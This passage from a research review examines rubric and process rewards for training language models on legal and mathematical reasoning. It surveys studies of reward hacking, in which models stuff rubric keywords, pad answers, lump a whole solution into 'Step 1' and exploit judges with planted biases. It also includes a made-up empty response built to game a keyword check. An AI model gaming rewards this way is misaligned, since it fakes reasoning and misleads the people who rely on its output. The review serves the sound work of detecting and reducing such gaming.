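The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B-Base again, using the rubric score instead of the outcome reward. Their main measure was Verified Pass@1024, the chance that at least one of 1,024 attempts has both a correct answer and sound reasoning. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, it was 62.6% (about 19 problems) after rubric training, compared with 26.7% (about 8) after outcome training. The rubric-trained model also did better when only the answer had to be correct, at about 84% compared with about 58%.

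Mang and colleagues found that miracle steps fell by 71% across their test problems, from 175 to 50. Neglected preconditions fell from 232 to 113, and unverified assumptions from 213 to 167. Errors that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, which they attribute to longer, more detailed solutions with more room for small mistakes.

According to the paper's appendix, the counts behind the 71% leave out every solution that Gemini gave a perfect rubric score, because the rubric couldn't have caught a fault in those. If rubric training produced more perfect scores, as one would expect, this rule may also have removed more of the rubric-trained model's remaining miracle steps.

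### How independent the verification is

Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the rubrics, scored the solutions that trained the reward model, and judged whether the final models' reasoning was sound. Training could therefore have taught these models to write reasoning that Gemini accepts rather than reasoning that is valid.

Mang and colleagues checked Gemini's judgements by having people mark some of the same solutions. Gemini accepted only 9 of the 304 solutions people marked as unsound, but rejected 93 of the 555 they marked as sound. It was therefore stricter than the annotators, although the paper says it made very few spurious accusations. It rejected sound solutions from both models at almost the same rate, 16% after outcome training and 17% after rubric training, so it showed no sign of favouring the rubric-trained model.

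The human labels also allow a comparison that doesn't depend on Gemini:

| Training | Correct answers checked | Sound reasoning | Unsound reasoning | Share unsound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | 403 | 251 | 152 | 37.7% |
| Rubric reward | 457 | 304 | 153 | 33.5% |

The rubric-trained model wrote about a fifth more sound solutions, mainly because it got more answers right. The share of correct answers with unsound reasoning fell by only four points, and a rough 95% confidence interval for that difference includes zero. This improvement is much smaller than the headline results suggest, but the two results don't contradict each other because the sample includes easier problems than AIME's.

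Verified Pass@1024 is also sensitive to rare mistakes by the judge. If Gemini accepts 3% of unsound solutions, a problem with 50 unsound solutions and no sound ones has a 78% chance of passing, assuming the mistakes are independent. This could inflate the results for both models. Measuring how often a single response is sound would be more robust, and more relevant to a court that reads only one response.

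A formal proof checker would be more independent than any language model. *VeriLogic* (2026) rewards submitted logical proofs separately from the final answer, so a correct answer with a failed proof doesn't earn the proof reward. This is a good solution for problems that someone can translate into formal logic, but much of a legal judgment is hard to translate that way.

### Issue trees from court judgments

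For legal problems, the court's judgment can be the reference. Lee, On and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*, used 24,406 Korean civil and administrative judgments to create the LEGIT dataset. A language model extracted the facts of each case and turned the court's reasoning into a tree of issues, each recording what a party argued and what the court concluded.

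In one case, the beneficiaries of an insurance policy sue the insurer after a death. Their claim is at the top of the tree. Below it is the question of whether the policy covered the event, and below that whether the accident was sudden, fortuitous and external. The model being trained receives the facts and the claim, and must predict the court's final order and explain its reasoning.

The judges had already written down their reasoning, so nobody had to label the steps. The researchers inspected 50 of the automatically prepared training cases and found that one was unanswerable and three were partly unanswerable. About 6% of the issues had defects, mostly arguments with no basis in the stated facts.

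A response can earn ten points:

$$\text{score} = 5\,I_{\text{order}} + \frac{2}{N}\,n_{\text{covered}} + \frac{3}{N}\,n_{\text{correct}}$$

Here $I_{\text{order}}$ is 1 if the final order is right and 0 otherwise, and $N$ is the number of issues below the top of the tree. The response covers $n_{\text{covered}}$ of these issues and reaches the court's conclusion on $n_{\text{correct}}$. With four issues, a response that gets the order right, covers three issues and reaches the court's conclusion on two scores 5 + 1.5 + 1.5, or 8.

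Lee and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, with GRPO twice, once using the full score as the reward and once using only the final order. A 27-billion-parameter model judged responses during training, and a different model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judged the 300 test cases.

| Training | LEGIT score | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.02 | none |
| Reward for the final order | 4.31 | 18.6 hours |
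| Reward for the full score | 4.77 | 41.6 hours |

The full reward more than doubled the training time because the judge had to check every issue. Its higher LEGIT score is expected, since training directly aimed at that score. More interestingly, it also led to more correct final orders than a reward for final orders alone, which contradicts the view that grading the reasoning must reduce accuracy. But Lee and colleagues give no figures for the difference in accuracy, ran each method only once, and didn't compare the two at equal training time.

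The model trained on the full score also covered fewer issues than before training, though it decided more of them correctly. The formula never deducts points for raising an issue, so the cause is probably indirect. Suppose a case has six issues and the model would decide one of them correctly 40% of the time. Raising that issue earns an average of 2/6 + 0.4 × 3/6, or about 0.53 points. If raising it also lowers the chance of a correct final order by more than 11 percentage points, the model loses points on average. This explanation fits Lee and colleagues' finding that a wrong conclusion on a smaller issue harms the larger one more than leaving the smaller issue out.

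That trade-off is worrying for a court, which might prefer a response that raises every required issue but gets one wrong, because a judge can correct a visible mistake more easily than a missing step. A designer could give coverage more weight or make some issues compulsory.

Issue trees would still suit LexNum well, because its questions also come from court documents. A language model could extract the court's findings on liability and insurance along with the final sum, including findings that don't affect the sum. LEGIT has few such claims, if any, because Lee and colleagues removed every judgment containing terms such as "compensation for damages" or "negligence rate" to avoid cases that depend on a judge's discretion.

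### Why these rewards helped when others failed

Liu and colleagues got no useful signal from the process rewards they tried on artificial problems. In the risk-of-bias experiments, a general-purpose judge did worse than an outcome reward alone. Several differences could explain why Mang and Lee and their colleagues had more success.

The reference material is the most likely explanation. Both groups gave the judge specific criteria for each problem, so it didn't have to decide for itself what good reasoning looks like. Lee and colleagues tested part of this by also giving judges the full court judgment and having them rate whole responses from 0 to 10. Different judges agreed less on those ratings than on scores built up issue by issue, so breaking the judgment into narrow questions made scores more consistent than supplying it whole. The experiment didn't measure the effect on training.

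The judge's skill also matters. Ding and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter judge to find the first error in a solution, and their main model improved more with this judge than with the same judge before that training. In the LEGIT study, lawyers agreed closely with each other (0.87 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). They agreed less with the strongest language models (0.62 to 0.74) and much less with a 4-billion-parameter model (0.20). A small untrained judge could therefore easily score answers badly even with a good rubric.

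The form of the reward can also matter. When Ding and colleagues rewarded the proportion of steps before the first error, the model began to skip steps it was unsure about, and progress stalled. A simple penalty worked better. It gave 1 for a sound solution, 0 for a flawed solution with the right answer and −1 for a wrong answer. In a group with rewards of 1, 0, −1 and −1, the flawed solution gets an advantage of +0.30. In a group with 1, 1, 0 and −1, it gets −0.30. The model can therefore learn from flawed solutions while sound ones are rare, and training discourages them once sound ones are common. The penalty raised accuracy on mathematics and science questions, reduced the share of flawed solutions and added less than 20% to the training time.

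The task may also matter. On Liu and colleagues' price problems, plain GRPO led the models to answer "Unknown" every time, so a process reward had little good reasoning to reinforce. Solutions to mathematics problems and court cases can be partly successful, and a graded score can rank them.

Model size explains less. Liu and colleagues' largest model had 3 billion parameters, slightly fewer than the 4 billion in the two successful studies, and LexPam's accuracy rose even though its model had only 1.5 billion. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so this ranking of explanations is a judgment.

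### Three claims about better reasoning

Researchers often describe their results as better or more faithful reasoning, which can mean three different things. The text may cover more of what it should. The reasoning may be valid more often, with each conclusion following from what comes before it. Or the stated reasoning may have produced the answer, rather than being a plausible justification for an answer the model already had.

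| Study | More complete text | More often valid | Reasoning produced the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, outcome reward | Not measured separately | Yes, according to a model judge | Not tested |
| Ding and colleagues, penalty for flaws | Not measured | Yes, with some human checks | Not tested |
| Mang and colleagues, rubric reward | Longer, but completeness not measured | Yes according to Gemini, less clearly according to people | Not tested for the reward |
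| Lee and colleagues, issue-tree reward | No, coverage fell | Indirect support | Not tested |

LEGIT provides only indirect support because its judge checks whether a response reaches the court's conclusion on each issue, without assessing the argument for it. A model can reach the right conclusion on an issue for the wrong reasons, as it can with a final order. Among the procedural rewards covered earlier, there was slight evidence that step-by-step rubrics improve the validity of reasoning, while the published results for LexPam and the programmed risk-of-bias checks show only that answers were correct more often.

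None of these studies establishes the third claim for any reward. Mang and colleagues' experiment with unexplained answers comes closest to testing it, and its results count against the claim for at least some solutions. A judge reviewing a written decision can check whether it is complete and valid without knowing how the model reached it. But a law firm that wants to use the model's explanation to predict how the model will handle the next claim needs to know whether the model relied on those reasons.

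Researchers could test whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer by editing that reasoning. In the operating-loss claim, they could change the insurer's payment in the model's text from zero to 2,000 yuan, alter the facts to match, and let the model continue from there. If it now arrives at 2,292.92 yuan, the insurance step affects the calculation. If it still writes 3,692.92, the answer probably didn't depend on that step, even if a judge had scored the step highly.

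## How models game procedural rewards, and what reduces it

A model can also earn procedural credit with almost no reasoning. A response to the operating-loss claim might read: "I have considered liability. I have taken the insurance into account. I have carried out the calculation. The compensation is 5,275.6 yuan." This response names all three traffic elements without applying any of them. It doesn't identify who was at fault or what the policy pays, and the compensation it gives is the whole loss instead of 3,692.92 yuan.

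LexPam's keyword program would presumably still find full coverage in the empty response, which would earn 0.1 for coverage and 0.1 for format, or 0.2 in total. An honest response that analysed fault properly but left out insurance and made a multiplication error would earn 0.167. If a model wrote one empty response and three of these honest ones, GRPO would give the empty one an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others −0.58.

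This response is made up. Zhang and colleagues published no coverage scores, so their results don't show whether training pushed LexPam toward responses like it. Law students rated LexPam's responses highly, so it can't often have written anything this empty. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) lists parroting rubric keywords among the ways models exploit rubrics, but it presents this account as a synthesis of the literature, not an established finding.

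Models have gamed other procedural rewards during training. A model trained on SRaR's raw step credits put its whole solution into "Step 1", and Ding and colleagues' model skipped uncertain steps.

The closest studies of empty compliance use open-ended questions, such as requests for medical advice. These questions have no final answer to check, so the whole reward comes from a rubric.

### Training with a weak judge and a strong one

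In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated two causes of gaming. The judge may mark criteria as met when they aren't, or the rubric may leave out something that matters. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric. The reward was the weighted share of criteria that a judge marked as met.

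They trained the model twice in each field and changed only the judge. They chose the judges by comparing candidates' verdicts with the majority verdict of a panel of three leading models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on about 92% in both fields. The weak judge erred mostly by accepting criteria it should have rejected. In science, it wrongly accepted 19.8% of criteria and wrongly rejected 4.4%.

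The panel did not affect the training rewards. It graded the responses separately with the same rubrics, so any gap between its scores and the training judge's comes from differences between the judges, not the questions or criteria.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers tested the model on 300 prompts and found the criteria that the training judge now accepted but had rejected at the previous test. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of these newly accepted criteria that all three panel members reject:

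$$\text{exploitation rate}=\frac{\sum_{c\in B} w_c}{\sum_{c\in A} w_c}$$

Here $A$ is the set of criteria that the training judge newly accepts across all prompts, $B$ is the set of those in $A$ that the whole panel rejects, and $w_c$ is the weight of criterion $c$. Suppose the judge newly accepts ten criteria of equal weight, and the panel rejects four unanimously and a fifth by two votes to one. The rate is 40%, because $B$ excludes the fifth criterion.

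With the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, against the weak medical judge, the rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

A rise in the rate of wrong acceptances is better evidence of gaming than the rate itself, because a judge that makes occasional mistakes will newly accept some criteria wrongly even if the model has learned nothing. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude from the strong judge's steady rate that better judging reduces hacking without eliminating it, but ordinary judging errors could also explain much of that rate.

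Results on HealthBench, an outside benchmark of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, support the finding for the weak judge. The model trained with that judge peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps, then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge was still improving at the final test, where it scored 0.316.

### How the judges were fooled

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge accepted a criterion and the whole panel rejected it. GPT-5.4 described why each error happened, and the researchers grouped the descriptions into three kinds. The examples here are made up to show how the same errors could arise in a traffic claim.

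| Kind of error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | The criterion asks for the policy's limit and the sum it pays, and the response gives only the limit |
| Treating implied content as stated | 34.6% | The criterion asks what the policy pays, and the judge infers "nothing" because the response takes 70% of the whole loss |
| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | The criterion concerns the compulsory policy, and the response discusses a different one |

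The error in the second row would be especially damaging in law, because a judge that fills in missing reasoning can't detect a skipped step. The judge made these errors despite grading instructions to accept a criterion only if the response met every part of it.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each kind were nearly the same for both judges, in both fields and throughout training. A better judge should therefore make fewer errors, but of the same kinds. Splitting compound criteria into separate ones might reduce errors of the first kind, though the study didn't test this.

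### What better judging didn't fix

A different problem remained with the strong judge. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare medical responses from the original model and the model trained with that judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it did not.

The panel also rated the responses on a scale of 1 to 7. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The panel preferred the original model in all four training runs. Using the strong judge cut the loss in overall quality by more than half, but even in the science run, its best case, the trained model won only 37.6% of comparisons made without the rubric.

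Mahmoud and colleagues think the content of the rubrics explains this. They had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts, and 90.2% of the weight was on presence criteria, which a response meets by containing something. Only 8.6% was on absence criteria, which included both bans on unwanted content and checks that a claim is true. During training, the share of presence criteria that responses met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Responses grew longer and made more claims, including more false ones.

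This imbalance is hard to avoid because a rubric writer can list the facts a good answer should contain, but not all the ways an answer can go wrong. Adding another relevant-looking fact therefore has a good chance of earning credit and little chance of losing any.

The evidence for this explanation is correlational, as Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge. They didn't change the balance of criteria and retrain the model. They also trained only one model per configuration, so their confidence intervals don't cover the variation between training runs. The reference judges are language models too and may share errors with the training judges, although as a panel they agreed with human experts about as well as experts agree with each other.

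A later paper, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), found a similar reversal in medicine across three training runs. Without a rubric, two judges from different companies preferred the untrained model in 65.7% and 93.6% of comparisons. In science, one judge preferred it in 1.2% of comparisons and the other in 90.3%. The medical result therefore looks reliable, but judgments of overall quality in science seem to depend heavily on the judge.

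A court might also accept a longer response if the extra text contains required findings, so the loss of conciseness in the medical result would matter less than the loss of factual correctness. The list of required findings is also shorter. LexPam's traffic list has three elements, while the medical and science rubrics averaged about 26 criteria per prompt. A response that names all three elements earns no further reward by adding more. A short list therefore reduces the incentive to pad a response, but not the incentive to mention elements without saying anything substantive about them.

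### A judge with a known weakness

In June 2026, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, reproduced the gap between reward and quality under controlled conditions. They didn't rerun the earlier experiments. They gave a judge a weakness on purpose, so they knew exactly what the model could exploit. The reward was

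$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{unbiased}} + \alpha\, b$$

where $J_{\text{unbiased}}$ is an ordinary rubric score and $b$ is 1 if a second judge finds a particular feature in the response and 0 otherwise. The bonus $\alpha$ was 0.5 in the main experiments. The rewarded features were specific words, phrases of blessing, praise of the response itself, and a fixed format.

They trained a 4-billion-parameter model with each bonus on two tasks, following instructions and answering health questions. They counted exploitation as starting at the step when the two scores had diverged and the feature had become common in high-scoring responses. The model exploited the bonus in six of the eight runs. In the table, the benchmark is IFBench for instructions and HealthBench for health.

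| Task and bonus | Exploitation began | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions, untrained model | none | 31.7 |
| Instructions, no bonus | none | 33.3 |
| Instructions, specific words | step 116 | 27.3 |
| Instructions, fixed format | step 301 | 27.3 |
| Instructions, self-praise | step 478 | 23.7 |
| Health, untrained model | none | 42.8 |
| Health, no bonus | none | 47.4 |
| Health, phrases of blessing | step 68 | 43.2 |
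| Health, specific words | step 91 | 44.4 |
| Health, self-praise | step 460 | 36.1 |

The bonus for specific words is the closest observed case to keyword filling. The model learned to collect the bonus on both tasks, and it ended with a lower benchmark score than the model trained without one. LexPam's reward has the same form, with the score for the sum in place of the rubric score and keyword coverage in place of $b$. But the coverage weight is only 0.1, and a program checks the sum, so LexPam's model has less freedom to drift than one whose whole reward comes from a judge. Legal keywords can also prompt useful reasoning, which an arbitrary bonus word probably wouldn't.

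Wang and colleagues also found that, within each task, models began exploiting a bonus earlier when the rewarded feature was more common in good responses than in bad ones at the start of training. If good responses already contain a feature, training reinforces it along with the useful reasoning. This suggests that a model would quickly find a bonus for the word "insurance", because responses that handle a traffic claim well usually contain it. The pattern is suggestive at best, because each task had only three successful runs.

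How fast the behaviour spread seemed to depend on how easily the model could produce it. When asked directly, the model used the specific words in every trial but managed the fixed format in only 66%, and the format also spread the slowest. Legal keywords would also be easy for a model to write when asked.

The same researchers built an agent that looks for the start of exploitation in training logs. The agent can read the prompts, rubrics, responses and visible scores, but not the separate bonus. It compares early responses with late ones, hypothesizes what has changed, and narrows down when the change began. The best version found exploitation in all six runs, and its estimated start was on average 20 steps from the reference start. Two monitors that examined each step on its own missed three of the six.

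It makes sense that comparing responses over time helps, because a sentence such as "I have taken the insurance into account" looks harmless in a single response but suspicious if it appears in nearly every late response and few early ones. The agent has so far been tested on only one weakness at a time in one small model, and it doesn't repair the reward.

### Using a stronger judge

Nearly all the direct evidence on remedies comes from open-ended answers. For rewards on reasoning steps, the only related evidence is for better judges and for penalties on errors.

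A stronger judge makes gaming harder because it accepts fewer empty or partial responses. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, a stronger judge stopped exploitation from rising, though it couldn't penalise faults that the rubric left out. Ding and colleagues' trained judge also helped more than the untrained one in mathematics. No study described here compares weak and strong judges on a legal procedure.

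Cost is the main practical obstacle to using a stronger judge. In one experiment on reducing gaming, the stronger judge cost about 20 times as much per token as the training judge, so the researchers used it only for periodic tests. Designers can avoid both this cost and the judge's errors by using a program to check any steps that code can verify, such as whether the sum follows from the recorded insurance payment.

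### Penalising errors and empty claims

An absence criterion rewards the model for leaving out unsupported material. A traffic rubric could include "does not claim to have checked the policy without stating the result", which the made-up response at the start would fail. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest adding such criteria but didn't test them.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* provides the most direct test. Its method, ProRubric, attaches a failure clause to each part of a rubric. If the response does what the clause forbids, such as delaying urgent care, that part earns nothing. Before training, the researchers added an unnecessary high-risk test to answers in 300 clinical cases. This raised an ordinary rubric reward by 0.3 points on average but lowered the ProRubric reward by 5.8.

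The effect on training was less clear. Removing the failure clauses lowered the trained model's score on a separate set of physician-written criteria from 36.8 to 34.5, about as much as scores varied between training runs. The clauses clearly penalize bad additions, but this experiment doesn't establish how much they improve the model.

Ding and colleagues take a similar approach to reasoning steps by penalizing flawed solutions. The penalty applies to any error the judge can find, so nobody has to predict the errors in advance.

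Absence criteria can't replace presence criteria, because a response can satisfy an absence criterion by leaving the topic out. For example, a designer who bans inventing an insurance payment also has to require the response to state what the policy pays.

### Stopping before quality falls

If a model improves before it starts gaming the reward, the designer can keep an earlier version. It is hard to know when to stop, though, because the training judge's score keeps rising. Mahmoud and colleagues propose the self-internalization gap, a signal that needs no outside judge.

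At each test, the model writes ten responses to each of 300 prompts with the rubric in view. The researchers then measure how probable the same model finds those responses with and without the rubric:

$$\Delta = \operatorname{mean}\bigl[\ell^{\text{prompt}}(o)-\ell^{\text{cond}}(o)\bigr]$$

Here $o$ is a response, $\ell^{\text{prompt}}$ is its average log-probability per token when the model is given only the prompt, and $\ell^{\text{cond}}$ is the same average when the model is also given the rubric. If these are −1.2 and −0.9, the gap $\ell^{\text{prompt}} - \ell^{\text{cond}}$ is −0.3. The gap moves towards zero as the model learns to write the same responses without the rubric as with it.

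In all four main runs, the gap closely followed the panel's score, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and the gap's best point came within 100 training steps of the panel's. With the weak judges, the gap stopped improving partway through training, while the training judge's own score peaked at or near the end. The method would therefore have helped a designer who had access only to a weak judge.

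But the gap measures how well the model has absorbed the rubric, so it can't show what the rubric lacks. With the strong medical judge, the gap kept improving until the end of training, and the resulting model was the one that lost to the original when the panel judged without a rubric. The same could happen with a keyword list. If seeing the list makes a model write "I have taken the insurance into account", a model that always writes that sentence will have a small gap. Mahmoud and colleagues tested the method only on open-ended answers. For a required procedure, it would be useful only with a list that already requires real analysis.

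### Dropping criteria at random

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, argue that a fixed rubric makes shortcuts easy to learn, because a trick that satisfies a criterion earns credit at every training step. Their method removes a random part of each rubric before computing the reward and draws a new selection at the next step:

$$R_{\text{kept}}=\frac{\sum_{j\in S} w_j\,c_j}{\sum_{j\in S} w_j}$$

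$S$ is the set of criteria that the method keeps at this step, $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the response meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise. All the responses in a GRPO group are scored on the same set $S$, so their rewards remain comparable.

The researchers trained models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical and science rubrics, using GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. They tested each model on unfamiliar questions with a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter medical model's score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% after about 240 steps and then declined, while its score from the training judge on the same questions rose to 72%. Late responses consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, the most literal example in these studies of a model producing the form of an answer without the content.

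Dropping about half the criteria slowed the decline. Between steps 400 and 600, the 8-billion-parameter model's average score in medicine was 30.1% with dropout and 28.2% without it. In science, the averages were 57.4% and 50.4%. Peak scores were similar with and without dropout, but the science model still fell 16.4 points from its peak with dropout, compared with 21.5 without it. In medicine, dropping half the criteria didn't help the smallest model. These figures come from one run per condition.

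Dropping similar criteria together worked better than dropping each one independently. Suppose three criteria all reward a clear structure, and each has a 50% chance of being dropped. Dropping them independently removes all three only 12.5% of the time, so a model that uses structure to game the reward usually still earns credit for it. Dropping them as a group removes all three half the time. Giving more weight to the criteria on which responses differed most scored slightly worse than no intervention (27.0% compared with 28.2%).

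Dropout has been tested only on open-ended answers, and it looks poorly suited to a short list of required elements. Yang and colleagues always keep at least three criteria, so their method would drop nothing from LexPam's traffic list. Even with a longer list, a response that names every element gets full marks whichever criteria are kept. Their analysis implies that dropout leaves the average direction of training unchanged and works by adding noise, mostly to responses whose advantage depends on one criterion. That noise can make a model learn keyword filling more slowly, but keyword filling still earns a higher reward.

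### Making criteria hold together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes much of the problem to rewards that combine separate criteria in a weighted sum, because meeting easy criteria can make up for missing a hard one. In a medical answer, a reminder to drink water can earn as much reward as a correct decision about whether the patient needs emergency care.

ProRubric sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the phases of a procedure. A group earns its weight only if the response meets every criterion in it:

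$$\tilde R=\frac{\sum_k \tilde w_k\prod_{i\in I_k}q_i}{\sum_k \tilde w_k}$$

Here $I_k$ is the set of criteria in group $k$, $q_i$ is 1 if the response meets criterion $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $\tilde w_k$ is the group's total weight. Suppose the insurance phase of a traffic claim has three equally weighted criteria: naming the policy, giving its limit and stating what it pays. A response that only names the policy gets a third of the phase's credit under a weighted sum and none under ProRubric.

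The researchers measured the incentive to game the reward before training by editing the untrained model's answers to the 300 clinical cases. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the ordinary rubric reward by 7.3 points. The same edit changed the reward by −0.3 points when they grouped the same criteria without rewording them, and by +2.2 under ProRubric. Rephrasing an answer without changing its meaning moved each reward by about one point. Deleting the most important advice lowered the ordinary reward by only 0.9 points. A language-model judge can therefore reward empty mentions much as a keyword program does, although these edits don't show what a model will learn from the reward.

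They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model three times with each reward. The table shows its score on rubrics like those used in training and its score for appropriateness. Appropriateness depends on separate criteria written by physicians, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. A language model graded both.

| Training reward | Rubric score | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
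| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, with a lower length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Shorter responses barely helped, so length alone doesn't explain the fall in appropriateness. Grouping the same criteria recovered about a third of the loss. This complicates Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation, because the reward can improve without any new criteria. Missing criteria may still account for some of the remaining loss.

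ProRubric's model still scored 17 points lower on appropriateness than the untrained one, and its answers were about three times as long. ProRubric still adds the group scores together, so a model can make up for a failed phase by doing well in another. In medicine, a single overall score for the whole checklist worked about as well as ProRubric, which suggests that the benefit there comes from not rewarding each criterion separately. In science, ProRubric's rewritten groups recovered 7.5 points of appropriateness, compared with at most 3.2 for the simpler alternatives.

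The wording of criteria also mattered. In science, naming an item without analysis earned no detectable reward, because many criteria required a derivation. A legal criterion such as "states how much of the 5,275.6 yuan the compulsory policy pays" would be similarly hard to satisfy with a keyword.

Of these remedies, ProRubric comes closest to rewarding a model for following a procedure, because its groups represent phases such as ruling out emergencies and deciding what the patient should do next. But the experiments covered open-ended answers, and none tested whether a model followed prescribed steps to reach a checkable result.

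Grouping also risks judging errors. ProRubric asks the judge for one verdict on each group, which turns several simple criteria into a compound one, and Mahmoud and colleagues found that the most common judging error was accepting a compound criterion when only part of it was met. It might be safer to have the judge assess each criterion separately and a program combine the verdicts. Groups should also stay small. When every criterion was in one group, all the responses in about two thirds of the sampled sets got the same reward, which left GRPO with nothing to learn from those sets.

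### Attacking the rubric before training

A designer can also look for loopholes before a model exploits them. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automates this search. One language model writes a response that meets every criterion in a rubric but has a serious flaw, and a separate judge confirms the flaw. Another model then revises the rubric. The system accepts the revision if the flawed response now fails at least one criterion and a reviewer finds the valid criteria intact. It repeats this process for up to seven rounds.

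In one of their examples, a response correctly names Paris as the capital of France but says the city is in Asia. The original rubric checks only the name, so the response gets full marks until the revision adds a check on the location. For a traffic claim, an attacker could correct the sum in the empty response from the start of this section and submit that. A repaired list would then have to require the policy payment and the reason for it, instead of the word "insurance".

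Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on pairs of responses in which one was known to be better. Their repaired rubrics scored the better response higher in 77.1% of pairs, averaged over nine test sets, compared with 70.1% for rubrics a language model wrote in a single attempt and 74.0% for the best competing method. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible flaws instead of writing a concrete flawed response. The rubrics hardly grew, so the improvement came from better criteria rather than more criteria.

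Yang and colleagues also trained three small models on 2,000 open-ended chat queries. The repaired rubrics gave the best result on 13 of 15 measures, including all those that adjust for length or style. This is indirect evidence of less gaming, since models commonly exploit rubrics by writing longer and more heavily formatted answers. But they didn't report whether the reward and an independent measure of quality diverged during training, so the effect on gaming is still uncertain.

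The repair process needs many language model calls for each rubric, and a mistaken judge can introduce a bad criterion. LexNum would need far fewer calls because one list serves every claim of the same type, so a designer would have only three lists to repair. A lawyer could then review every revision. The judge would also need the statute, because without it, a response with the right sum and no insurance analysis might not look flawed.
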